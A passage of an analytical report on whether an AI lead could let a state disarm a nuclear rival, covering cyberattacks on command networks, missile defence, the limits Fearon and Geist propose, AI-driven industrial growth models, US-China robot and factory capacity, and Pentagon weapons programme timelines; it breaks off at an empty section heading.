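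Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help disarm a nuclear-armed state, and also the hardest to assess. Hackers would probably need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and if the state discovered them, it might think a nuclear attack was starting. They would have to test their software on a replica instead of the real target, and the replica would only be as accurate as their knowledge of a secret system.

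Fearon adds that the effect would be temporary. Unless the attacker also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government, the defender would eventually restore its communications and could then fire. Winter-Levy likewise suggests that a cyberattack might delay the response, giving the attacker time to track the rival's submarines and missile trucks.

Defenders can also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if the country is destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone. Fearon recommends stricter air gaps and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Some protections for a command network, such as letting junior officers launch on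 their own authority, would make an accidental launch more likely.

This defence is vulnerable because the people who run it could be compromised. Fearon asks what would happen if AI could brainwash or blackmail officers or even national leaders, and says he doesn't know what could be done. He adds that a country facing such an AI would have bigger problems than its nuclear forces. This dismisses the problem a little too quickly, because spies have always used bribery and blackmail, and an attacker wouldn't need mind control to corrupt a few officials. The defender's best protection is probably to have many separate systems, since a handful of insiders couldn't disable them all.

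### Missile defence

A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defence has to detect the launch, predict the path of a warhead moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell it from decoys and hit it. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage only 11 of the well over a thousand that Russia has, and it would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11.

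AI could improve missile tracking, help tell warheads from decoys and speed up the design of cheaper interceptors. But the models would need good data on enemy decoys, and rivals could hide that data or mislead anyone watching their missile tests. Rivals could also fire from unexpected directions, use hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight, or launch more decoys than the defence could handle. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

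Missile defence looks more useful after a first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's launchers. In the example with 100 launchers and k = 0.99, a defence that stopped 95 per cent of the surviving warheads would raise the chance that none got through from 37 to 95 per cent, if each surviving launcher fired only one. The defence would help much less against a submarine, which may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a single submarine escaped and fired 100, the same defence would have less than a 1 per cent chance of stopping them all.

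A state that faced a perfect missile defence could stop relying on missiles. According to Fearon, Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly out of concern about American missile defences. He also suggests that a desperate government could hide small nuclear devices in the enemy's country beforehand. He and Winter-Levy both point out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Nuclear devices would be much harder to hide than drones and far more dangerous to leave in place, so this would surely be a last resort.

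### Fearon's case that deterrence will hold

Fearon objects to arguments that give AGI any ability the laws of physics allow, because every defence then fails by assumption. He instead asks what even a superintelligence could not do, and proposes several limits.

Physics is the most obvious limit on what an AI could do, since no AI will build a missile that travels faster than light. Randomization is another. If a general chooses between plans by flipping a coin in private, an AI can't know the result until the order goes out. In principle it could predict the result from the exact forces on the coin, but it has no way to measure them.

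Complexity also limits prediction. Fearon's example is next week's lottery numbers, which depend on so many unseen interactions that nobody can collect enough information to forecast them. He also thinks organisations would slow an AI down, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree.

He then argues that AGI could end nuclear deterrence only by making a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence possible. A disarming strike would need thousands of pieces of hardware, software and human work to succeed together on the first attempt, without a rehearsal. An air traffic control system is also very complex, but it runs every day, so engineers can learn from its failures, which they can't do with a first strike. An AI could estimate the odds from simulations, but no one would have real data to check whether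 the estimate was excellent or badly wrong.

On this view, a rival would strengthen its forces whenever the attacker's chances improved, and few leaders would think the possible gains worth the risk. A huge economic lead wouldn't help much either. Fearon compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The winner is often the side that cares more about the issue, which is why the United States has so little power over North Korea.

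Some of these limits protect the defender more than others. Choosing a submarine's route at random can hide where it will go next, but it doesn't help once a drone is following the submarine. The limit on testing is the strongest, although an attacker could still test part of its plan. A navy could secretly trail another country's submarines for a year and check its tracking against satellite pictures of them returning to port. It could not rehearse destroying them all at once, along with every silo and truck. Fearon concludes that AGI "will not" repeal the nuclear revolution, but his analysis supports the more modest claim that it is unlikely to.

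### Geist and Moon on the limits of computation

Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and his colleague Alvin Moon look for limits on AGI in physics and in computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

This might matter when combining reports from different sensors. If a satellite, a listening post and a drone each report ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the reports that refer to the same vehicle. If each reports 20 vehicles, the number is about 6 followed by 36 zeros. Some methods avoid checking every possibility, but no known method quickly finds the best match in every case once there are three or more sets of reports.

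According to Fearon, Geist argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that results like this make it certain that AGI could not solve the tracking problems behind a disarming strike. Winter-Levy wasn't sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right, because a problem can be intractable in the worst case but manageable in most real cases. Finding perfect delivery routes is intractable in the same sense, yet companies plan routes for thousands of vans every day. They can accept a route that is slightly too long, whereas an attacker that needs a k of 0.9995 can accept few approximate answers. The theory is therefore a reason to doubt that AGI could solve the tracking problems, but not proof that it couldn't.

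Geist's point about missing information is harder to answer. He said in an interview on KBIA (2023) that you "can't make up for knowledge you don't have just by buying a bigger computer". If no sensor has detected a submarine, no amount of analysis will reveal its exact position.

He also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. *Military Deception* (2019), which he wrote with Marjory Blumenthal, had already claimed that technologies of misdirection were winning out over the long-standing American ambition to see everything on the battlefield. According to a review in Insight Turkey, his book describes "fog-of-war machines" that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead the enemy. Other writers list these machines among the weapons that would give the leader in AI its advantage, but Geist sees them as a reason to expect deterrence to survive. Perry World House's *Exploring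 the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* takes him to mean that better deception would make a disarming strike less reliable.

A country far behind in AI might still lose this contest if the leader learned to see through its decoys. Geist's argument is strongest when both sides have good AI, or when a trick, such as putting a steel roof over a road, works no matter how capable the observer is.

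### Pimpale's case that a large AI lead endangers deterrence

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) that the technologies needed to disarm a nuclear-armed state are known but have always been too expensive to build at the required scale. He thinks a country with a large AI lead could automate most of the engineering and paperwork and cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The foundation's commentary is the opening of the same article, so it is not an independent assessment.

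His main idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to counter it. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the rival could no longer overcome the defence by building more missiles.

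In his longer analysis, a surprise attack in peacetime looks most feasible. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons and most of their submarines and bombers at known bases, so the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Its missiles could arrive in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to understand the warning and give an order. AI-assisted hacking might add to the confusion, though he doubts it could shut down the warning systems outright. Radar satellites and underwater drones would track the submarines, and as many as 100,000 interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles the rival still launched. He expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make the attack easier for a leader to consider.

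Surprise would make disarmament easier, but submarines would still be the main obstacle. Suppose the attacker has a 0.9995 chance of destroying each of 95 fixed targets and a 0.9 chance of destroying each of five submarines. Its chance of destroying them all is about 56 per cent, and almost all of the risk of failure comes from the submarines. The defender could make the attack harder within days by sending more submarines to sea and moving its trucks out of their garrisons. Pimpale accepts that a higher state of alert would make disarmament much more difficult.

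His cost estimate also has a problem. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and another 21 to 22 per cent on sales and administration. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching their products. If AI made research, sales and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching the products by about 70 to 80 per cent.

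Pimpale thinks part of this is possible, since some components are expensive mainly because of their design and testing. A satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 though its parts may be worth a few thousand. But a country that built 100,000 interceptors would already be spreading its research costs over all of them, so materials and factory work would make up more of the price. Many of the interceptors would also be on the wrong side of the Earth when a missile took off.

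Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to go from a sufficient AI lead to being able to carry out the attack. This is a judgment from a study he calls qualitative, and he doesn't put a number on a "sufficient" lead. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Using the formula given earlier for the window, L + C − F, a seven-month lead would be enough only if a rival needed more than 17 months to field a counter after catching up in AI, assuming a two-year build-up, or more than 53 months, assuming a five-year one. Decoys and extra patrols take much less time, and a rival could start on them before it had caught up. New submarines take years, however, and Pimpale expects the leader to answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise another.

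The attacker would also have to choose between secrecy and intimidation. If it built its forces openly, its rival might give in without a war, but would have time to prepare. If it built them secretly, it would have to hide a vast space programme, perhaps by disguising it as a civilian one, and a single good spy could ruin the plan.

### Fast takeoff and the speed of the response

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's confidence in deterrence depends on defenders having time to react. They told 80,000 Hours that the important comparison is between how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If AI went from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, the defender might face what they call a window of vulnerability. The defender's bureaucratic delays could create one even if AI improved more slowly.

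They think that some obstacles would remain even then. The laws of physics would still apply, and armies would still need time to test systems, change their doctrine and practise. Leaders would also have to trust the AI's findings. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100 per cent certainty. She doubts that he would accept this without question, let alone launch hundreds of warheads because of it. But she also says that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus", and that governments should take the possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely. She recommends reviewing nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and bringing AI experts into nuclear policy.

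Institutional slowness is only partly reassuring, because it affects the defender too. An attacker whose army adapts slowly would still have a temporary advantage over a rival that adapts even more slowly. Even the fear of such an advantage could push a state towards war.

Winter-Levy points out that rivals would notice some breakthroughs much sooner than others. Filling the oceans with sensors or building thousands of interceptors would take years and be easy to see. An AI system that analyzed existing satellite images and intercepted signals far better than before might leave no outward sign. A defender's forces could become easy to find without the defender knowing, so it would have to send extra submarines to sea and put more decoys on its roads before it had proof that it needed them.

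## Economic models of AI-driven growth, robot factories and military output

A state that wanted to disarm or outgun a rival would have to manufacture the weapons, and Pimpale's attack alone needs up to 100,000 interceptors. F, the time it takes to turn a new design into a large force, therefore depends heavily on how fast factories can expand. Several economists and AI researchers have modelled what would happen if machines did the work in those factories. Their estimates range from a few per cent of extra output after 20 years to a doubling every year, mostly because they make different assumptions about which jobs machines could take over.

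### How robots could build more robots

Today, more machines are of little use without more people to run them. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this is why Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

AI could loosen this limit in steps. It would first do mental work, such as designing parts, scheduling production and teaching unskilled workers to do skilled jobs. Output would rise until factories ran short of manual workers. AI-controlled robots would then do the physical work. Finally, those robots would build more robots, along with the chips, power plants, mines and factories that robots need. Output could then grow as fast as this whole supply chain could reproduce itself. If the chain doubled every year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years, while a rich country's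 human workforce would hardly change.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe similar stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They think human workers directed by AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories using today's physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is manufacturing with atomic precision, which might double output in weeks or days. Some bacteria copy themselves in 20 minutes, so very fast self-copying is possible, but nobody has a design for a machine that can do this and also produce military equipment such as tanks.

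The step from thinking to physical work is the most doubtful, because an AGI that can do desk work might not be able to fit a gearbox. Binder expects the gap to be short, because an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control. He thinks robots have mainly lacked enough intelligence, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible, but it gives little evidence of how reliable such robots would be after a year in a dusty factory.

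The effect of AI on growth also depends on which kind of work it automates. Trammell and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make copies of themselves. Automating research would speed this up but might not cause it alone. On this view, a state with excellent AI scientists but ordinary factories could have the world's best weapon designs and still produce fewer weapons than a rival.

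### What the growth models predict

Binder bases his estimate on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aircraft factory, for instance, buys aluminium, and an aluminium smelter buys electricity and ore. He adds data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything and robots did all the work. He finds that it could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

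A rough check gives a similar figure. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and produces nearly $30 trillion of output a year. If it turned all that output into new capital and needed no extra workers, its capital would grow by about 40 per cent a year before accounting for wear and double in roughly two years. The economy in Binder's model grows faster because it runs its machines for more hours and shifts towards heavy industry.

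Robots and computer chips add little to the cost in his model. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. His longer analysis, *The AI industrial explosion*, finds that even if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories kept their current hours, output would double in just over two years.

That rate applies only after the economy has rebuilt itself around robots. Binder expects the first doubling of total output from today's level to take several years, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. A state would therefore spend the first years of an industrial explosion preparing for faster growth, and its rivals could see the construction.

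Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use standard growth models to examine whether AI could cause explosive growth. They define this as world output rising at least 30 per cent above its previous peak in one year, about ten times the usual rate. Their first argument is about returns to scale. When AI can do the work, extra output can buy more capital and better technology, which raise output further. New ideas get harder to find as technology improves, which slows this loop, but growth still accelerates if β + r is greater than 1. Here β measures how much output rises with capital, and r measures how much technology improves with more research. They use an estimate of 0.32 for r from American data, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. Many economists would put β near 1 when machines do all the work, because two identical factories should produce twice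 as much as one.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs no new technology. Growth passes 30 per cent a year if c, the cost of the computers that do one worker's job, is at most s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate c at about $15,000, based on the amount of computing the human brain does, so an economy that invests a fifth of its output would pass that rate. But estimates of the brain's computing vary enormously. If the true figure were ten times higher, c would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of the robot's body. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that number because the models have never been tested in such conditions.

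Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model with three connected parts, which turn investment into computing power, computing power into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output. Some of that output pays for more computing. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in the model's standard version, growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, and passes 30 per cent a year when AI can do between half and 70 per cent of them. If the model assumes cautious investors, companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who can't change jobs, growth is still 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

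GATE also produces some results that its makers reject. It put growth at 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and it recommended investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone. A more basic problem for estimating military output is that it treats a task as automated once there is enough computing to do the thinking. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that the model does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. Because it leaves out the need for robots, it can't be used to estimate how many missiles the economy would make.

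### Weak links, energy and chips

Economists who expect slower growth usually start from the tasks that machines can't do. Suppose a missile has ten parts, each of which takes the same number of workers, and AI does almost all the work on nine of them. If every worker moves to the tenth part, the factory can make about ten times as many missiles. If the tenth part needs a rare skill and none of the other workers can make it, output stays the same.

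Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They measured how automation contributed to American growth over the past 70 years and ran the same process forward. In their simulation, output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. A military planner could ignore a gain that small. But Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry was already automated. The simulation also assumes that automation continues much as it has in the past, so it gives little guidance on what would happen if AI learned most of the remaining jobs within a few years.

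Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same idea to a faster change. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly one task substitutes for another. With a tenth of tasks left to people and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. The formula assumes that people can move freely to the remaining tasks and that AI can do a practically unlimited amount of work on the others, which it could not do while computers were scarce. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. Most of the dispute is therefore about how soon machines could do nearly all jobs and how easily displaced workers could move to the rest.

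RAND offers a middle case. In its simulations from 2025 to 2045, AI agents that work on their own add an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, compared with a world that uses AI only as a tool. According to RAND, this difference compounds until the economies with such agents are nearly four times larger by 2045. Such a gap would matter far more in a long rivalry than in a short war.

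Physical limits slow growth in Binder's model but do not stop it. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so doubling or tripling the cost of extracting copper and nickel would make little difference. Oil is a bigger problem, since growing the economy fourfold would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. Long construction times slow growth more when the economy is growing fast, because money tied up in a half-built factory could have doubled elsewhere. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

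Chips could be a harder limit. One reader of Binder's longer analysis argued that extra spending might not quickly expand production of the most advanced chips, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of all capital to hold back growth, but he conceded that his data might obscure the problem by grouping chipmaking into a larger industry. The reader's worry seems justified for the early years, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and extra spending couldn't immediately create a second supplier.

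Governments could also choose to forbid the robots. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt a ban would last, because the military and economic rewards would tempt every state. They expect controls to resemble those on nuclear weapons, which slowed the weapons' spread but didn't stop it.

### How much output a lead buys

If output doubles every D months, then after t months it is 2^(t/D) times its starting size. A rival that starts on the same path L months later has grown for t − L months, so the leader's output is 2^(L/D) times the rival's.

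The growth models therefore have very different military consequences, even when economists would call all of them dramatic:

| Case | Doubling time | Advantage from a 6-month lead | Advantage from a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potlogea and Ho: slower GATE case, 12% growth a year | 6.1 years | 1.06 times | 1.12 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year | 2.6 years | 1.14 times | 1.3 times |
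| Binder: robot economy that reinvests half its output | 20 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Binder: robot economy that reinvests everything | 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Illustration: much better robots | 3 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| Illustration: very fast self-copying machines | 1 month | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Growth in world output of 30 per cent a year would be unprecedented, but at that rate a six-month lead would give a state only 14 per cent more output than its rival. None of the calculations that use today's physical technology gives a state overwhelmingly more output from a lead of a year or less. For that, output would have to double every few months, which would require machines that nobody knows how to build.

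The formula also assumes that both states start with industries of the same size. If the rival's industry is m times larger, the leader's advantage falls to 2^(L/D) divided by m, and the leader needs a lead of D × log2(m) to match the rival. A state with a fifth of its rival's factories would need a lead of about 2.3 doublings, or 28 months at a one-year doubling time.

The two states may not reinvest equally, either. Suppose one state starts two years early but spends half its output on its citizens, so its economy doubles every 20 months. If its rival reinvests everything and doubles every 12 months, the rival catches up three years after it starts. A government that could hold down its people's living standards would therefore have an advantage. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a discussion between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, raises the possibility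 that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race.

If growth sped up as an economy got larger, the leader would gain a bigger advantage than the formula suggests. Davidson models this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In his equation, output at time t is Y / (1 − kYt), where Y is the starting output and k determines how fast output grows. If one economy starts 1.5 times larger than another, by the time it has grown tenfold the smaller one has grown only 2.5-fold, and the ratio of their outputs has risen from 1.5 to 6.

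Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade among themselves and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output and would have to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the second condition is harder to meet. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to places that already have factories and workers, such as Germany, and the new robots would then be there. A rival can also buy a robot and take it apart. Kokotajlo's argument that leaks and spying happen at human speed is less reassuring here, since a rival with capable AI could study a captured robot at machine speed.

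In the same Forethought discussion, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, since rich economies have taken about 30 years to double. That would be true only if the extra output came from better technology, but in Binder's model the leader has more of the same machines. India's economy is about twice the size of South Korea's, but its army's equipment is not 30 years ahead of South Korea's.

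### What American mobilization shows about turning output into weapons

The United States is the best-known example of a country that quickly turned industrial output into weapons. Its factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Defence spending rose from under 2 per cent of national output in 1940 to about 37 per cent in 1944.

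Over the same four years the whole economy grew by only about three quarters. Real defence spending therefore rose nearly 40-fold, while economic growth alone would have raised it less than twofold. Almost all the rest came from moving workers, steel and factories out of civilian production. A country that puts 20 per cent of its output into weapons can match one with four times its output that puts in 5 per cent. If output doubled every year, raising the share from 5 to 20 per cent would make up for being two years behind.

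*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects growth rates for particular weapons. American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. Tank production grew 4.5-fold a year, doubling in under six months. Human managers and workers have therefore already expanded the output of complicated weapons faster than Binder's robot economy would grow.

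The United States could expand military production quickly in the Second World War because it started from very little and had a huge civilian industry to convert. Aircraft output tripled in 1941 but rose only about 12 per cent in 1944. Synthetic rubber, which had almost no existing industry, took four years to build up even with unlimited government money. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and didn't reach its peak rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. The United States also had more than two years between the start of the war in Europe and the attack on Pearl Harbor, when nobody was bombing its factories.

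More recently, American and European production of artillery shells grew about 1.7-fold a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, having barely grown before. These governments were supplying a war rather than fighting for survival, and a robot economy in peacetime might convert just as slowly. Automation would remove one delay that the Americans faced in 1943, when they had to train a crew for every bomber. A software pilot that works in one aircraft can run in all of them. Binder expects an automated state to need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers.

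Exponential growth would also make old arsenals less important. In an economy that doubles every year, each year's production is about as large as everything the country had made before. After a few doublings, the tanks and ships a state owned at the start would matter little, and only its nuclear weapons would keep their value.

### Factories in China and the United States

American factories had 393,700 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). China had five times as many. The IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) gives the Chinese total as about 2 million and describes how the country's new Five-Year Plan puts robots at the centre of its industrial policy. China installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, while the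 United States installed 34,200. American installations recovered to 38,000 in 2025, according to the IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), and the IFR estimates that China's were about ten times higher.

Chinese firms supplied 57 per cent of the industrial robots sold in China in 2024, up from about 28 per cent over the previous decade, according to IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined*. The United States has more factory robots per worker, partly because it has fewer than 13 million manufacturing workers while China has over 100 million. China's larger workforce would be an asset in a period when AI directed human manual labour.

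These machines are mostly arms bolted to the floor, and their numbers grow slowly. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, with production doubling about every eight years. It also made 16 million drones, with production doubling in under three years, and 81,000 four-legged robots, doubling every ten months. Production of humanoid robots doubled every six months but reached only about 16,000, mostly in China. Buyers wanted them largely for research and publicity, since they can't yet do much useful work. Even if production kept doubling every six months, it wouldn't reach 10 million a year until about 2030, or about 2034 if it slowed to doubling every year.

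Factories and parts would limit production if robots suddenly became useful. A new plant can start production in six to nine months in China but takes two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States takes six to ten months, so existing car factories would be a valuable military reserve. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all reducers were used for them. Chinese suppliers are expanding fastest.

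Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year, because drones need fewer special parts and small workshops can assemble them, as they have in Ukraine. Both estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion. They leave out robots that build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter only after several waves of production.

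China's lead is larger in some other industries. The International Energy Agency estimated that China made more than three quarters of the batteries sold worldwide in 2024, and drones and mobile robots run on batteries. Chinese shipyards build more than half of the world's new merchant ships by tonnage, while American yards build about 0.1 per cent. Merchant ships differ from destroyers, but the same docks, cranes and welders can build transports and repair damaged warships. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Binder expects electricity to be one of the slowest inputs to expand.

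China benefits if factories matter more than AI models. If industrial capacity doubled every year, the seven-month American lead in AI that Pimpale describes would multiply American capacity by 1.5. China would still have more than three times as many industrial robots, though the two countries would be nearly equal in total manufacturing value, where China's current lead is less than twofold. The American lead is also shorter than the extra time it takes to build a factory in Ohio rather than Shanghai. A seven-month lead in AI would outweigh China's industrial lead only if doubling times fell to a few months, and the first factories to double that fast might well be Chinese.

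The United States has two ways to change this balance. Together with its allies, it produces more than half of world output. South Korea and Japan, the largest shipbuilders after China, build most of the merchant ships that China doesn't. The United States also leads the effort to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which a robot workforce would need in enormous numbers. Davidson thinks the most likely way for one side to outgrow the other is for the United States and its allies to extend these export controls. That plan would rely on Korean, Japanese and German factories at least as much as on American AI, so those countries would have a strong say in how the weapons were used.

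## Tests of AI and records of weapons programmes

The United States takes more than ten years on average to design, test and decide to buy a major weapon before mass-producing it. That is far longer than the seven months by which Pimpale thinks it leads China in AI. How much of that time AI could save depends on which stages are slow and why. Records of past programmes help to show where the delays are and what causes them, and tests of current AI give some idea of which work it can do faster than people.

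### What happens in each stage

Design turns a military need, such as a missile with a longer range, into drawings, software and lists of parts. Simulation uses a computer to predict how the design would behave. AI could shorten these stages most because they are desk work. It could compare thousands of designs in the time a team of engineers takes to compare a few. However, the accuracy of the predictions depends on the measurements behind them. Engineers trust computer models of ordinary flight because they can check them against a century of flight records, but they have far fewer measurements of flight at many times the speed of sound.

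Prototyping means building the first working examples of a weapon. AI could write instructions for the manufacturing machines and find suppliers, but the parts would still take time to arrive. Physical testing then shows whether the weapon works in the air, at sea or on land. Some tests are slow because they measure how weapons age. To check whether a rocket motor will work after ten years in storage, engineers can heat it to make it age faster, but heat doesn't speed up every kind of decay equally.

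Approval includes safety certificates, legal reviews, budgets and the decision to buy. AI could draft most of the documents in minutes, but officials would still need time to trust them. Production comes last, and robot factories might speed it up.

### How long American programmes take

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the average major programme now takes just over 12 years from its start to initial operational capability, when the first units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Programmes that had already reached this point took 11 years on average. Those that had not expected to take about 12.4 years, and GAO thinks more delays are likely. These figures exclude secret programmes, which may be faster.

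Military Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) has a misleading headline, because 12 years is a programme's total length, not its delay. But in the article, Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, explains that programmes increasingly develop immature technology through a faster Pentagon route, which is supposed to produce a prototype or a first usable version within two to five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on this route started with immature technologies. The F-15EX, a new version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, started with mature technologies and reached full production within five years.

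Testing and approval cause delays too. The end of initial operational testing for the Navy's MQ-25 carrier drone has slipped by 26 months. UNIAN's *Пентагон перенес сроки поставок вооружения для армии США*, which relays a Breaking Defense article about the GAO review, reports that a hypersonic cruise missile programme has almost no slack left in its schedule, even though the Air Force cut its planned test flights from seven to five. By October 2025 the Air Force had approved only seven of about 80 certification plans for the new presidential aircraft, even though it is a converted airliner whose basic design is well understood.

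Software programmes can be just as slow. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and over $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme wasn't using feedback from the people who would operate the system. AI could have written the code much faster, but that wouldn't have fixed this problem.

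Some of the delay comes from how the Pentagon budgets. The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?* quotes a GAO finding from June 2026 that the department must commit money years ahead, before it fully understands a programme, and often measures success by how much it has spent. The armed services began overhauling their rules in 2025. In December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* concluded that their plans still didn't give managers enough power to make trade-offs, partly because the services were reluctant to give up that power. An AI adviser could recommend trade-offs but couldn't compel senior officers to accept them.

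### What faster design would save

Suppose a programme takes 12 years and spends 40 per cent of that time on design and simulation. If AI did this work ten times faster, it would take about six months instead of 4.8 years, and the whole programme would take about 7.7 years. The table shows what happens if other stages speed up as well. All the shares are made up, and real programmes vary a lot.

| Stage | Today (years) | Design ten times faster | Testing and approval also twice as fast | Every other stage also twice as fast |
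|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prototyping | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Physical testing | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Approval | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Production of the first units | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Total | 12 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 |

The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is T × (1 − p + p/s), where T is the original time, p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster it gets. Even if design took no time, the programme would still take 7.2 years. Making design a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only another five months, while doubling the speed of testing and approval would save 22 months.

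Everything after design counts towards F in the earlier formula for the leader's window, L + C − F. If F is 7.2 years, a state with a seven-month lead has a window only if its rivals need more than 6.6 years to field a counter after catching up in AI. If every stage after design went twice as fast, that threshold would be three years. In practice F would be longer, because equipping a large force takes longer than equipping a few units.

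The example may underestimate how much time AI could save. Programmes lose years when a weapon fails a test and engineers have to redesign and retest it. If AI improved designs enough to cut three rounds of testing to one, testing would take a third of the time even if each test took as long as before, and the 7.7-year programme would take 6.1 years.

### What made crash programmes fast

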